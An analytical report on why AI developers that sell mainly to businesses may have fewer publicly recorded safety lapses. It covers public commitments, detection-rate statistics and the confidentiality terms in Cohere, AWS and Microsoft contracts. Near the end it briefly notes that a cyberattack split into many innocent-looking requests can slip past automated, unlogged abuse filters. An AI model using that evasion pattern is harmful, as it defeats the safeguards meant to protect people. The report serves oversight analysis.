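# AI developers that sell mainly to businesses, and why few of their safety lapses become public

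## The companies, their promises and the question

Some of the companies that build large AI models sell them mainly to other organisations, such as banks, telephone companies and government departments. Cohere, a Canadian developer, has built its whole business this way. Amazon and Microsoft sell AI largely through their cloud computing divisions, which rent computing power and software to businesses. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI are better known for assistants that anyone can use on a phone. All seven companies have made public safety promises, such as to test their most capable models for dangerous abilities and report what those models can and cannot do. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI seem to appear more often than Cohere, Amazon or Microsoft in journalists' and researchers' lists of broken promises. This could be because the latter three act more safely, have promised less or receive less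 scrutiny. The gap may also be smaller than it looks.

### What the companies sell

An enterprise-focused developer is a company that builds AI models and earns most of its AI revenue from businesses and governments rather than individual consumers. Cohere fits this definition. Its Command models generate text, and its North platform lets a customer's staff set up agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks. According to Cohere's launch announcement, *North 2*, the October 2026 version can run in the cloud, on the customer's own premises, or "air-gapped", meaning on machines with no connection to outside networks. Customers can also run other developers' models on the platform in place of Cohere's.

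Cohere had 300 customers in October 2026, about twenty times as many as a year earlier (Dina 2026, *‘Frontier fatalism’*). They include Bell Canada, Fujitsu, the accounting firm PwC and two large Canadian banks. The Canadian government has agreed to invest up to $1.14 billion in the company. In September Cohere signed an agreement to merge with Aleph Alpha, a German developer. If regulators approve, the merger would add to Cohere's public-sector business in Europe. If Cohere's North fails on an air-gapped system inside a bank, the bank's staff see the failure, and Cohere may hear of it only if they report it.

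Until the summer of 2026, Nova was the main line of Amazon's own AI models. In July Amazon began winding down most of that line, including the high-end Premier and Omni models, though it still supports them for existing customers (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*). On 1 December it launched a new flagship, Ergo, designed for business agents and software development. Ergo has open weights, so anyone can download the numbers that make up the trained model (Amazon, 2026). Customers can run it on their own hardware or through Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models over the cloud (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). Outside researchers can test the model as much as they like, but Amazon cannot see what a customer does with a downloaded copy.

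Other companies' models are at least as important to Amazon's AI business as its own. Herrera (2026) writes in *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet* that for most of the period since ChatGPT appeared, Amazon's main value in the industry was hosting developers such as Anthropic in its data centres. Bedrock sells Anthropic's Claude models alongside Amazon's own, and Amazon announced in *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026) that customers could now also run Claude in their own data centres.

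Microsoft mixes its own and other companies' models even more closely. It builds a family of models called MAI, and in November it added seven models for developers and businesses, including ones for coding, cybersecurity and images (Microsoft AI, 2026, *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance*). Its best-known AI product is Copilot, a set of assistants built into programs such as Word, Excel and Outlook. By October 2026, Copilot was sending some tasks to OpenAI's models, some to Anthropic's and some to Microsoft's own, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a commentary that draws on reporting by The Information. In July, *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026) described Microsoft shifting some features from its partners' models to MAI.

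Microsoft is both a developer and a downstream provider, the usual term for a company that builds its own product on another company's model. If Copilot gives a harmful answer, the model may be OpenAI's and the safeguards around it Microsoft's, so a list of lapses could reasonably put the failure under either company.

IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs also belong in this category. IBM sells its Granite models to large organisations as part of a much older software and consulting business. Writer, based in San Francisco, sells companies an AI platform built around its own models. AI21 Labs is an Israeli developer known for its Jamba models.

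Some companies are hard to classify. Microsoft offers a version of Copilot to individuals, and Amazon sells Alexa, a voice assistant for the home, so both have products that can fail in front of the general public. Anthropic is often grouped with OpenAI and Google, but its revenue looks much more like Cohere's. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, estimated in June that business customers supplied 80% of it. A forecast in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* predicted that 5.4% of US internet users would use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT. Figures from the corporate card company Ramp, cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), show that Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time in April. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports, based on the company's filing to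 go public, that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue flows through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic is an enterprise-focused developer by the revenue definition, and it is a useful test case because it is also one of the most closely watched AI companies in the world.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

A public commitment is a safety promise that a company makes to the general public. Any outsider can cite it and try to check whether the company has kept it. Two sets of public commitments cover most of these companies.

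The first dates from 2023, when the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, set out what the signatories promised:

- to have staff and outsiders attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour (a practice known as red-teaming), covering risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks
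- to share information about risks with governments and other companies
- to protect unreleased model weights from theft
- to encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities
- to develop ways of marking AI-generated content
- to report publicly on their models' abilities, limits and safety tests
- to carry out research on risks to society
- to put AI to work on problems such as climate change and cancer detection.

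Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the commitments in July 2023. Cohere and IBM joined in September with six others (Adobe, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple followed in July 2024. The signatories said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

The two rounds of promises in 2023 covered different models. The July signatories, including Amazon and Microsoft, made promises about models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. For the September group, which included Cohere, the White House changed the benchmark to each company's own most advanced model. Cohere's promises therefore apply to any model more powerful than its previous best. Read literally, the July promises apply only to models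 more powerful than the industry's best, so a company that trails the leaders could keep releasing models that those promises don't cover.

The White House did not set up any way to monitor what the companies did. Wang and colleagues point out that public reporting was the only one of the eight commitments that required a company to disclose anything. A company could therefore keep or break its promise to secure its model weights without any public record of it.

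The second set of promises came out of the AI summit that the British and South Korean governments hosted in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA's copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists sixteen original signatories. They include all four of the companies better known for consumer products, as well as Cohere, Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Anthropic. The others are G42, Inflection, Mistral, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. More companies joined later.

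Each Seoul signatory promised to publish a safety framework, a policy for finding and limiting severe risks from its most capable models, before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, explain how the company would keep its models below them, and describe what it would do if a model crossed one. The companies also committed not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could reduce its risk enough.

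Cohere, Amazon and Microsoft had all published frameworks by March 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index by a non-profit that evaluates AI models. IBM had instead summarised its existing governance practices.

Under the Seoul text, signatories should tell the public how they carry out the commitments, with two exceptions that are open to interpretation. They may withhold details that would make misuse easier, or that would reveal business secrets for too little public benefit. They should still give those details to trusted parties such as their home governments. Outsiders can't judge whether a company applies these exceptions fairly. A company that works mostly inside its customers' systems probably has more material it can call commercially sensitive.

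The other clause limits the commitments to "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose ones that match or exceed the most advanced in existence. Amazon's Ergo shows how hard that definition is to apply. In Amazon's own runs of DeepSWE, a public test of software engineering, Ergo scored 74.2, slightly above Anthropic's Opus 5.5 (71.3) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (71.2), which suggests it is a frontier model. But on an internal test whose tasks Amazon kept out of training, Ergo scored 65.4, well below Opus 5.5 (85.3) and GPT-6 Astra (80.8).

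| Company | White House commitments | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere | September 2023 | May 2024 |
| Amazon | July 2023 | May 2024 |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | May 2024 |
| IBM | September 2023 | May 2024 |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | May 2024 |
| OpenAI | July 2023 | May 2024 |
| Google | July 2023 | May 2024 |
| Meta | July 2023 | May 2024 |
| xAI | Did not sign | May 2024 |

Writer and AI21 Labs did not sign the White House commitments, and METR's index did not list them under the Seoul commitments in March 2025.

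### Two kinds of lapse

A lapse can be either a broken public promise or a failed safeguard. A company breaks a public promise if, for example, it said it would publish a safety report with each major model and then releases one without a report, even if nobody is harmed. A safeguard fails when a product does something its developer could and should have prevented. If an assistant in a bank's app shows one client another client's balance, that is a failed safeguard even if the developer never promised the public anything about bank balances. It may well also break a contractual assurance, which is a promise the developer made to the bank. The bank can enforce that promise, and both sides may keep it confidential.

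Outsiders learn of broken promises and model faults in different ways. Anyone with a web browser can notice that a promised report is missing. When a bank's client sees a wrong balance, the bank may trace the fault to the model, and the matter can end with a refund and an apology. Lists of either kind of lapse include only recorded ones, which are those that the press, researchers, a court, a regulator or the company itself has made public.

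### Three explanations

Developers that sell mainly to businesses may have fewer recorded lapses because they commit fewer. This is somewhat plausible, since a model that sorts invoices for trained staff has fewer ways to go wrong than a chatbot that talks to lonely teenagers, and a bank's compliance department will usually test a product before customers use it. But businesses increasingly give agents access to records, code and payments, where a single failure can do more damage than a bad answer in a chat.

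According to the fewer-promises explanation, these companies made fewer or vaguer public commitments, so they have less to break. The table above rules out the simplest version, that they signed fewer sets of shared commitments. Amazon and Microsoft signed the same two sets as OpenAI, Google and Meta, in the same months, while xAI, which has a reputation for lapses, signed only one. If the explanation is right, the difference must lie in the scope of the shared promises or in what each company promised on its own.

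Another explanation is that these companies have lapses at a similar rate, but fewer become public because the failures happen inside customers' systems and the assurances are in private contracts.

All three can hold at once. For broken promises, a rough formula shows how they combine:

recorded lapses = promises made × share broken × share of breaches that become public

A hypothetical company makes 40 promises and breaks a quarter of them, and half of the breaches become public, so it has 5 recorded lapses. A second company has only 1. It may have made only 8 promises, with the same rates of breach and disclosure. It may have made 40 promises but broken only one in twenty, with half of the breaches public. It may have broken a quarter of its 40 promises, with nine in ten breaches staying private. Or it may differ somewhat on all three factors, with 24 promises, a sixth of them broken and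 a quarter of the breaches public. All four cases produce the same count, so telling them apart requires separate evidence on the number of promises, the share broken and the share of breaches that become public.

A safeguard can fail even where nobody promised anything, so the first factor for failed safeguards is instead how much people use the product and for what. Having made fewer promises therefore explains little about why few of these lapses become public, and the other two explanations must account for most of it.

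The premise that these companies have fewer lapses also needs testing. Some of the gap may exist because failures in Copilot are recorded under OpenAI's name, and some because the people who compile lists of lapses mostly follow the most famous laboratories. A developer with 300 customers could also have far fewer recorded lapses than OpenAI but more per model released or per user.

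## How a broken promise becomes public knowledge

The rough formula above for broken promises is easier to use in symbols:

expected recorded lapses = N × q × v

N is the number of times a company could break a public commitment, q is the chance that it does so each time, and v is the chance that a breach becomes public. The fewer-promises explanation is about N, the lower-risk explanation is about q, and the lower-visibility explanation is about v.

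N counts occasions because some promises recur. A company that has promised a safety report with every major model has eight chances to break that promise if it releases eight of them. N can therefore be low because a company promised little or because it released few models.

Both q and v are averages over very different promises. For example, v is close to 1 for a missing safety report, whoever the company's customers are, but it may be close to 0 for badly guarded model weights.

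The table compares an invented consumer-facing developer with three invented enterprise-focused ones.

| Developer | N | q | v | Expected breaches | Expected recorded lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer-facing | 40 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 4 | 3 |
| Enterprise-focused, breaks fewer promises | 40 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Enterprise-focused, less visible | 40 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 4 | 0.3 |
| Enterprise-focused, promised less | 4 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

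The enterprise-focused developers have the same expected record, but the less visible one breaks ten times as many promises as the other two.

If recorded lapses are rare and independent, their count follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of seeing none is e^(−m), where m is the expected number. That probability is about 0.74 for each of the three enterprise-focused developers in the table, where m is 0.3, and about 0.05 for the consumer-facing one, where m is 3. A clean record is therefore about fifteen times as likely for any of the enterprise-focused developers. But it is equally likely for all three of them, so it gives no reason to prefer one explanation over another. A longer record wouldn't distinguish them either, since over a period ten times as long the expected number would be 3 for each of them.

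When counts are small, one more recorded lapse can also change the conclusion. The probability of exactly one recorded lapse is 0.22 when m is 0.3 and 0.15 when m is 3, so a single lapse is weak evidence for either value. Two lapses are nearly seven times as likely when m is 3. Recorded lapses probably also come in clusters, because a journalist who has caught a company once has a reason to keep looking. Clustering makes clean records more common than the formula implies.

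### When scrutiny suddenly rises

Researchers can separate the explanations by examining every company equally closely, for example by putting the same questions to each developer's model or checking every release against the same list of promises. This removes most of the differences in v, but only for things outsiders can access.

Another way is to find an event that increased scrutiny of some companies for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. Economists used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the five big American accounting firms, after the scandal at its client Enron in late 2001. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large listed US companies, which all had to find new auditors. The new auditors had strong reasons to check for anything Andersen had missed. Journalists and short-sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) also investigated these companies.

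In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023), Dyck, Morse and Zingales compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. They counted misconduct that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. This misconduct was already under way, so the extra scrutiny of former Andersen clients could not have deterred it.

The method assumes that Andersen's clients had committed fraud as often as other companies and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of it. If so, the share of fraud that is normally exposed equals the rate of exposed fraud at other companies divided by the rate at Andersen's former clients. For example, if fraud was exposed at 1% of other companies and 3% of former Andersen clients, that share would be a third.

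The actual results were close to this. The estimated share was 29% for frauds that auditors exposed, 34% for accounts that companies had to correct, 47% for securities fraud lawsuits and 52% for enforcement cases brought by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Dyck and colleagues' best estimate, which pools the auditor cases and the corrected accounts, is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%.

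The assumption that Andersen's clients behaved like other companies looks reasonable. They did no worse on eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounting from 1998 to 2000. In 2004–2006, after the special attention to them had faded, the two groups' rates of exposed misconduct did not differ significantly. The assumption that scrutiny exposed everything is surely too strong, but relaxing it would lower the estimated normal detection rate to below a third. A bigger weakness is that much of the "fraud" is only alleged, because companies settled the lawsuits before any verdict. The measure based on auditors also rests on only 21 cases.

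The one-third figure shouldn't be applied to AI. Executives hide fraud, but a company can't hide that it never published a safety report. Listed companies also have auditors and well-established accounting rules, and AI safety mostly lacks equivalents. Many breaches can still stay hidden in AI, though, as they can even at large companies that professionals are paid to check.

Exceptional scrutiny raised detection about threefold in this study, but the table's figure for the less visible developer requires a tenfold gap in v. A threefold gap would cut the expected count only from 3 to 1, and differences in N or q would have to explain the rest of the drop. The gap could be larger in AI than in accounting, since a contract may forbid the customer to discuss a failure. It should be much smaller for broken promises to publish something.

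The share of securities fraud that came to light through lawsuits was 47% at large companies but 29% at smaller ones. Dyck and colleagues argue that this is because lawyers always have a financial reason to sue a large company, but not always a small one. The other two measures available for smaller companies showed no such drop. A weaker financial incentive could also shield Cohere, since a reporter or lawyer would earn less from exposing one of its lapses than one of Microsoft's.

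AI has no close equivalent of the Andersen collapse. A leak of internal documents or a new law requiring developers to report incidents could serve a similar purpose. A lawsuit that forces a developer to hand over its records is less useful if the developer's own misconduct prompted it, because the companies examined would then be the ones that behaved worst.

### Estimating the lapses on nobody's list

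Capture-recapture is a way to estimate how many cases nobody has recorded. Biologists use it to count wild animals by marking the ones they catch, releasing them, and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. For safety lapses, the method uses two lists of recorded lapses instead of two catches.

Suppose one researcher lists 10 lapses by a group of AI developers. Another, working independently, lists 8, and 4 lapses are on both lists. The second researcher found 4 of the first one's 10, which suggests that the second list catches about 40% of all lapses. If 8 is 40% of the total, the total is about 20. The lists contain 14 different lapses between them, so about 6 are on neither. Lum and Ball (2015), in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, derive the general formula:

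estimated total = (length of list 1 × length of list 2) ÷ number on both

The formula works only if being on one list makes a lapse no more or less likely to be on the other. Two researchers who read the same newspapers will tend to find the same lapses, so their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. If one researcher covers chatbots and the other covers business software, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. Researchers can't tell from two lists alone which has happened. Lum and Ball have found that most lists of killings overlap too much.

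How much this matters depends on the odds ratio, which is the odds that a lapse is on the second list if it is on the first, divided by the odds if it is not. Independent lists have a ratio of 1. In the example, the number of unseen lapses is 6 times this ratio. At a ratio of 3, the estimate rises to 18 unseen lapses and 32 in total; at a ratio of one half, it falls to 3 and 17. A researcher who can only put limits on the ratio can still report a range. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) develops this approach formally.

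The US Bureau of Justice Statistics used capture-recapture to estimate how many people American police killed in 2003–2009 and 2011. *Assessment of Coverage in the Arrest-Related Deaths Program* (Banks, Couzens and Planty, 2015) reports that one official list had 3,620 killings and another 3,385. The lower of the bureau's two estimates of the total was 7,427 killings, 28% of which were on neither list.

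Lum and Ball argued that even this estimate was probably too low. In 26 states, officials compiling one of the lists found killings only through the media, and a killing that makes the news is probably more likely to reach the other list too. Lum and Ball measured how strongly lists of killings depended on each other in Colombia, Guatemala, Kosovo, Sierra Leone and Syria, where they had three or more lists to compare. When they applied those figures to the American data, the estimate rose to about 10,000, with roughly half of the killings on neither list.

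In the same data, a change in v can easily look like a change in conduct. The bureau's own list grew from 496 killings in 2009 to 689 in 2011, a rise of 39%. Banks and colleagues link the improvement in coverage to the bureau's new use of web searches to find cases. An AI company's record could worsen in the same way when a newspaper assigns a reporter to cover it.

A more serious problem for enterprise-focused developers is that capture-recapture can only estimate lapses that had some chance of reaching the lists. A failure that a bank keeps to itself has almost no chance of appearing on any public list, so the method will tend to undercount the lapses that the lower-visibility explanation is about. It also fails when numbers are small. If two short lists of Cohere's lapses had no entries in common, the formula would divide by zero.

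### Which companies attract attention

Campaigners and journalists have limited time, so they choose which companies to investigate. The sociologists Tim Bartley and Curtis Child studied these choices in the anti-sweatshop campaigns of the 1990s, which accused clothing and footwear companies of profiting from abusive factories. They followed 151 large US companies from 1993 to 2000, using 1,467 trade-journal articles to identify the campaigns' targets. Campaigners targeted about a quarter of the companies.

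Activists were more likely to target larger companies. In a model that controlled for size, heavy advertising or branding more than doubled the odds of being targeted, and a good reputation in the business world multiplied them by nearly 2.5. Companies with all of these characteristics were "nearly guaranteed to be a target of activism", Bartley said in Ohio State University's *Study Finds Why Some Firms are “Named and Shamed” by Activists* (2014). Activists were also more likely to target companies they had targeted before.

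Bartley and Child describe two clothing companies, Tultex and Liz Claiborne, whose products came from similar factories near each other in Mexico. Liz Claiborne faced scrutiny over its Central American suppliers, while Tultex, which had a much weaker brand, did not become a target. This contrast illustrates a difference in v. But conduct may have differed elsewhere in the industry. Bartley told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that he suspected companies that marketed brands but owned no factories "were more ruthless than the others" towards suppliers. If he was right, part of the attention those companies received reflected a higher q.

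Bartley and Child found that selling directly to the public did not by itself attract campaigners. After allowing for size, general retailers were among the least likely targets. Size and brand mattered more. If the same is true of AI, low visibility is a more natural explanation for Cohere's short record than for Amazon's or Microsoft's, since those two companies are enormous and famous. Their fame may not extend to their AI models, though, as far more people have heard of Amazon than of its Nova models.

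In the sweatshop study, Bartley and Child compared their trade-journal data with coverage in nine newspapers. The newspapers had picked up only a quarter of the targeted companies in 1994 and half in 1996. Lists of AI lapses that rely on the general press could have similar gaps, especially for products that only businesses use.

### How much companies disclose

Companies also help determine their own N and v by choosing what to say in public. In *Corporate Motivations for Sustainable Development*, Haddock-Fraser (2010) examined what the large companies in London's FTSE 100 share index disclosed about the environment in 2006. She classed 66 as close to consumers and 34 as selling to other businesses, and checked whether each reported any of 17 actions.

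| Action reported | Close to consumers | Business-to-business |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in absolute emissions | 76% | 26% |
| Use of renewable energy | 76% | 29% |
| External audit | 71% | 44% |
| Certified environmental management | 64% | 35% |
| Waste reduction | 59% | 50% |

The companies close to consumers reported each of the 17 actions more often, and the difference was statistically significant for 13 of them. The gap was most consistent for actions that don't save money, so Haddock-Fraser suggested that these companies were protecting their reputations. But she measured only what companies disclosed, and some of the business-to-business firms may have cut emissions without saying so. The groups also came from different industries, with nine of the ten producers of basic materials in the business-to-business group.

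Other studies disagree about the media's role. *Assessing corporate environmental reporting motivations* (Haddock-Fraser and Fraser, 2008), a study of the FTSE 250, found that companies close to the market received more media attention and were more likely to use some forms of environmental reporting. It did not establish whether the attention led to the reporting or the other way round. *Factors influencing the quality of corporate environmental disclosure* (Brammer and Pavelin, 2008), a study of about 450 large UK companies, found that size and industry affected the quality of disclosure but that media exposure had no effect on whether companies disclosed.

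For AI, the disclosure studies give some support to the fewer-promises explanation. A developer with no consumers to reassure may make fewer public statements, which leaves outsiders less to check. But a developer that promises to disclose and then stays silent has broken its promise, and outsiders should be able to see that. Cohere, Amazon and Microsoft have all promised to report publicly on their models. If they are as reticent as Haddock-Fraser's business-to-business companies, they should break that promise more often than consumer-facing developers do.

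### Whether expert customers catch more

An objection to the lower-visibility explanation is that faults should be easier to detect in business products than in consumer products, because businesses are much more demanding customers. A bank, for example, has engineers, records of what the software did, and money at stake. It can test a product before buying it and complain to the developer with some hope of a response.

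Evidence on how corporate fraud comes to light partly supports this. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examines all reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees, the media and industry regulators played a bigger part in exposing them than investors, auditors or the SEC. People were more likely to become whistleblowers if they had access to information or stood to gain a financial reward. A business customer often has good access to information about a faulty model, but it seldom has a reason to publicise the fault and may look careless for having bought the product.

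The objection therefore conflates two parts of v: the chance that someone notices a breach and the chance that they then make it public. If business customers notice 90% of breaches but only one in twelve of those becomes public, v is 0.075, the same as for the less visible developer in the table. Consumers may notice fewer faults but make more of them public, since posting a screenshot takes little effort.

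Expert customers could also reduce q. If a bank finds a fault during a trial and the developer fixes it, nobody else encounters it. Business buyers in other industries do sometimes make demands of their suppliers. Haddock-Fraser cites research on car makers that required suppliers to show environmental commitment. But in her own sample, companies that sold to businesses were much less likely to report certified environmental management, so pressure from buyers had not closed the gap.

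All this applies mainly to failed safeguards and contractual assurances, since spotting a missing safety report takes no expertise.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations lead to different predictions about evidence that outsiders could collect.

| Evidence | Lower risk (low q) | Fewer promises (low N) | Lower visibility (low v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public commitments | As many and as specific as other developers' | Fewer, vaguer or narrower | As many and as specific as other developers' |
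| The same promise, checked at every release | Enterprise-focused developers keep it more often | Those that made the promise keep it about as often as others | They keep it about as often as others, or less |
| The same safety test for every model | Their models fail less often | No clear difference | Their models fail about as often |
| A leak or a new reporting law | Few new lapses emerge | Failures emerge, but few break a public promise | Many old lapses emerge |
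| Private records of customers' complaints | Few serious failures | Serious failures, covered only by contracts if at all | Many serious failures that never became public |

A safety test result is limited evidence of how safe a model will be in use. Developers and customers add filters and other safeguards, so a model that does badly in a laboratory may be reasonably safe inside a bank. Customers may also give a model access to payments, and it may then fail even if it did well on the test.

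## What contracts with business customers promise and keep private

Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (Amazon's cloud division) publish their standard contracts online, so anyone can read what they promise a typical customer. A bank or government department may negotiate its own terms, which usually stay private. Outsiders have a much harder time learning whether a company has kept its contractual promises, and they can rarely do much if it hasn't.

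### What the standard terms promise

Cohere's *Commercial SaaS Agreement* (2025) covers customers who use its models through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model. AWS's *Customer Agreement* (2026) sets out its general terms, and its *Service Terms* (2026) add rules for Bedrock and other products. AWS has amended the *Service Terms* since the May version used here. Microsoft's *Data Protection Addendum* (2025) contains its main promises about data and security. The table uses the April 2025 edition, and Microsoft (2026) published the latest one in November.

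| | Cohere | AWS | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of customers' data | May use it to improve its products and share it with third parties | Only to provide the service or obey the law, with exceptions for some older AI services | Only to provide its products and for a few purposes such as billing |
| Security | Names no certification | "Reasonable and appropriate measures" | Meets three international standards (ISO 27001, 27002 and 27018), with yearly outside audits |
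| Uptime | No guarantee | Credits for downtime | Credits, under separate agreements |
| Copyright claims over a model's output | Pays, with no cap | Pays for listed Amazon services, with no cap | Pays if the customer uses the required safeguards |
| Cap on other liability | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees for the service at fault | Similar, under its general customer agreement |
| Notice of incidents | None promised | In a separate data addendum | Prompt notice of data breaches, to the customer |

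Cohere advertises air-gapped installation, but the data clause in its contract lets it share customers' prompts and fine-tuning data (the examples a customer supplies to adapt a model) with third parties, who may use them for their own purposes. Customers may not send Cohere personal information other than business contact details unless Cohere agrees separately, so a bank that wants to process clients' records needs another contract.

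AWS promises never to train base models on Bedrock customers' inputs and outputs, or to share them with the companies that built the models, according to its *Amazon Bedrock security, privacy, and responsible AI*. For some other AWS services, including Rekognition, which analyses faces and images, and Transcribe, which turns speech into text, AWS may use what customers send to improve its technology unless the customers opt out.

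Microsoft similarly promises not to train shared models on customers' data or pass their logs to model providers. Dragon Copilot, an assistant for doctors and nurses, is an exception. Under Microsoft's *Privacy & Security Terms*, its customers instruct Microsoft to train AI models on their data, which can include patients' health information. Microsoft tells customers who disagree to stop using the product.

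The copyright promises have conditions too. Cohere withdraws its protection if the customer is late with a payment or has breached the agreement. AWS covers its own models and products but doesn't list Claude or other companies' models on Bedrock, which may come with the seller's own terms. Microsoft's protection can depend on how a customer sets up a product. According to the licensing consultancy SAMexpert, customers who connect an outside model to Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents, lose protection for that model's output unless it runs in Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service with the required safeguards.

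### Which promises protect other people

Nearly everything in the table concerns the buyer's own losses. Data protection also helps the people whose records a customer holds, but the security standards cover how a company looks after information, not how its model behaves, so a company can meet them even if its model gives dangerous advice.

Acceptable-use rules do more to protect people outside the contract. In its Responsible AI Policy, AWS (2025) forbids customers to use its AI for intentional disinformation, unlawful tracking or sexual images of people who haven't consented. If Bedrock detects apparent child sexual abuse material, AWS may report it to the authorities. Microsoft has its own code of conduct and revises its rules often. In April, Microsoft (2026) extended its terms for restricted-access services to cover guardrails for high-risk content, and its *Summary of Changes* (2026)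 lists a November clarification of its responsible-use terms.

Usage rules in business contracts mostly bind the customer. A customer that uses a model for disinformation has broken the contract, and the developer may suspend its access, but the developer hasn't promised the victims that it will.

The terms for police use of Rekognition are unusually protective. AWS requires a trained person to examine the evidence independently before police act on a match in a way that could affect someone's civil liberties. Agencies may not use it for sustained surveillance of a person without independent review, except in emergencies. They must also tell the public how they use facial recognition. Amazon also has a moratorium on police using the face comparison feature in criminal investigations, except to find missing people. A developer can therefore use a contract to protect outsiders and even to make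 a customer disclose information.

AWS mostly makes the customer responsible for other dangerous uses. It states that its AI services are not intended for hazardous environments or critical systems where a failure could cause serious injury, and that customers are responsible for any liability from such use. Lilian Edwards and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Private Ordering and Generative AI* (2024), a pilot study of AI providers' terms in early 2023. They argued that providers were presenting themselves as neutral intermediaries, like search engines or social media platforms, even though their models generate the content.

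In Seoul, Cohere and AWS promised to test their models for dangerous abilities and to hold back any model whose risks they couldn't reduce. Neither company makes these promises to customers in these standard terms, so customers can't use the terms to enforce them, and a developer could break one without breaching any contract. The contracts can help keep failed safeguards from the public, but they can't hide missing safety reports.

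### How a failure stays private

Suppose an insurer uses a model on one of these companies' clouds to build an agent that handles claims, and the agent sends one claimant's medical records to another claimant.

If the insurer uses Microsoft's cloud and Microsoft discovers a security breach behind the leak, Microsoft must promptly tell the insurer, investigate and try to limit the damage. It works to a 72-hour timeline, although it warns that some details may come later. The insurer alone is responsible for telling anyone else. Privacy law may require the insurer to inform a regulator and the claimants, and some leaks become public this way.

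But Microsoft's clause requires it to report only breaches of security that expose, alter or destroy data. If the agent had told a claimant to stop taking her medicine, the clause would not require Microsoft to tell even the insurer. Cohere's standard terms do not require it to report either kind of failure, though customers must tell Cohere if they suspect unauthorised use.

The insurer might then ask for evidence that the system is secure. Microsoft hires independent auditors at least once a year and gives customers the auditors' reports, which must disclose any material findings. The reports are Microsoft's confidential information, so the insurer can read about a weakness but not publish it. If the reports don't meet its legal needs, the insurer can commission its own audit, but it must pay for the audit and keep it confidential. Both kinds of audit cover the security and processing of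 data, and would not normally examine whether the model gives bad advice.

The insurer may also have agreed not to talk. AWS forbids customers to make any "public communication with respect to this Agreement or your use of the Services". Read literally, this would stop an insurer on AWS from telling a journalist that its AI agent had failed. AWS customers often talk publicly about using it, so AWS evidently doesn't enforce the clause against everyone, but the clause still gives a cautious legal department a reason to say nothing. Cohere treats information about its technology and operations as confidential. Enterprise terms that Microsoft (2024) filed with the British government cover any non-public information that a reasonable person would consider confidential.

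Cohere's terms could also discourage outside testers, because they ban customers from using its API for benchmarking, which could include a researcher's safety test. AWS, which also sells mainly to businesses, lets customers run benchmarks and publish them if they include enough detail for others to repeat the test.

If the insurer complains, the outcome depends on what went wrong and where the insurer is based. AWS pays for downtime in credits, which leave no public record. It sends most other disputes with American customers to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge. In eight countries, including Brazil, Australia and India, the two sides must keep even the existence of the arbitration secret. The American clause has no such requirement, though arbitration papers aren't normally open to the public as court files are. Most European customers go to court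 in Luxembourg. Cohere sends lawsuits to the courts in Toronto, which would normally create a public record unless the companies settled first.

The contracts therefore support the lower-visibility explanation, but unevenly. Audit reports and incident notices stay between Microsoft and its customers. AWS's terms provide for secret arbitration in some countries, and Cohere's standard terms don't provide for it. The clauses also don't show how many safety lapses occur, because a company that never had one might use the same wording.

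OpenAI and Google also sell to businesses under contracts, so confidentiality can explain a gap in publicly known safety lapses between the companies only if it covers a larger share of AI use at Cohere, Amazon and Microsoft. That seems likely for Cohere because it bans personal and household use of its API.

### When the developer can't see misuse

Confidentiality affects whether people publicise a failure, but limits on storing data can prevent the developer from noticing it at all. Bedrock shows how strongly some customers want those limits.

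In April 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described an automated system in which no human reviewed customers' prompts or the models' responses. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* also said that Bedrock didn't store them. Software could still flag a harmful request as it arrived, but without a stored record, nobody at AWS could search later for misuse the software had missed, such as a cyberattack split into dozens of innocent-looking requests.

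Anthropic changed this in June when it released Claude Fable 5. Customers could use the model on Bedrock only if they let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have staff review them. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic considered this necessary to catch new attacks that got past its automatic filters.

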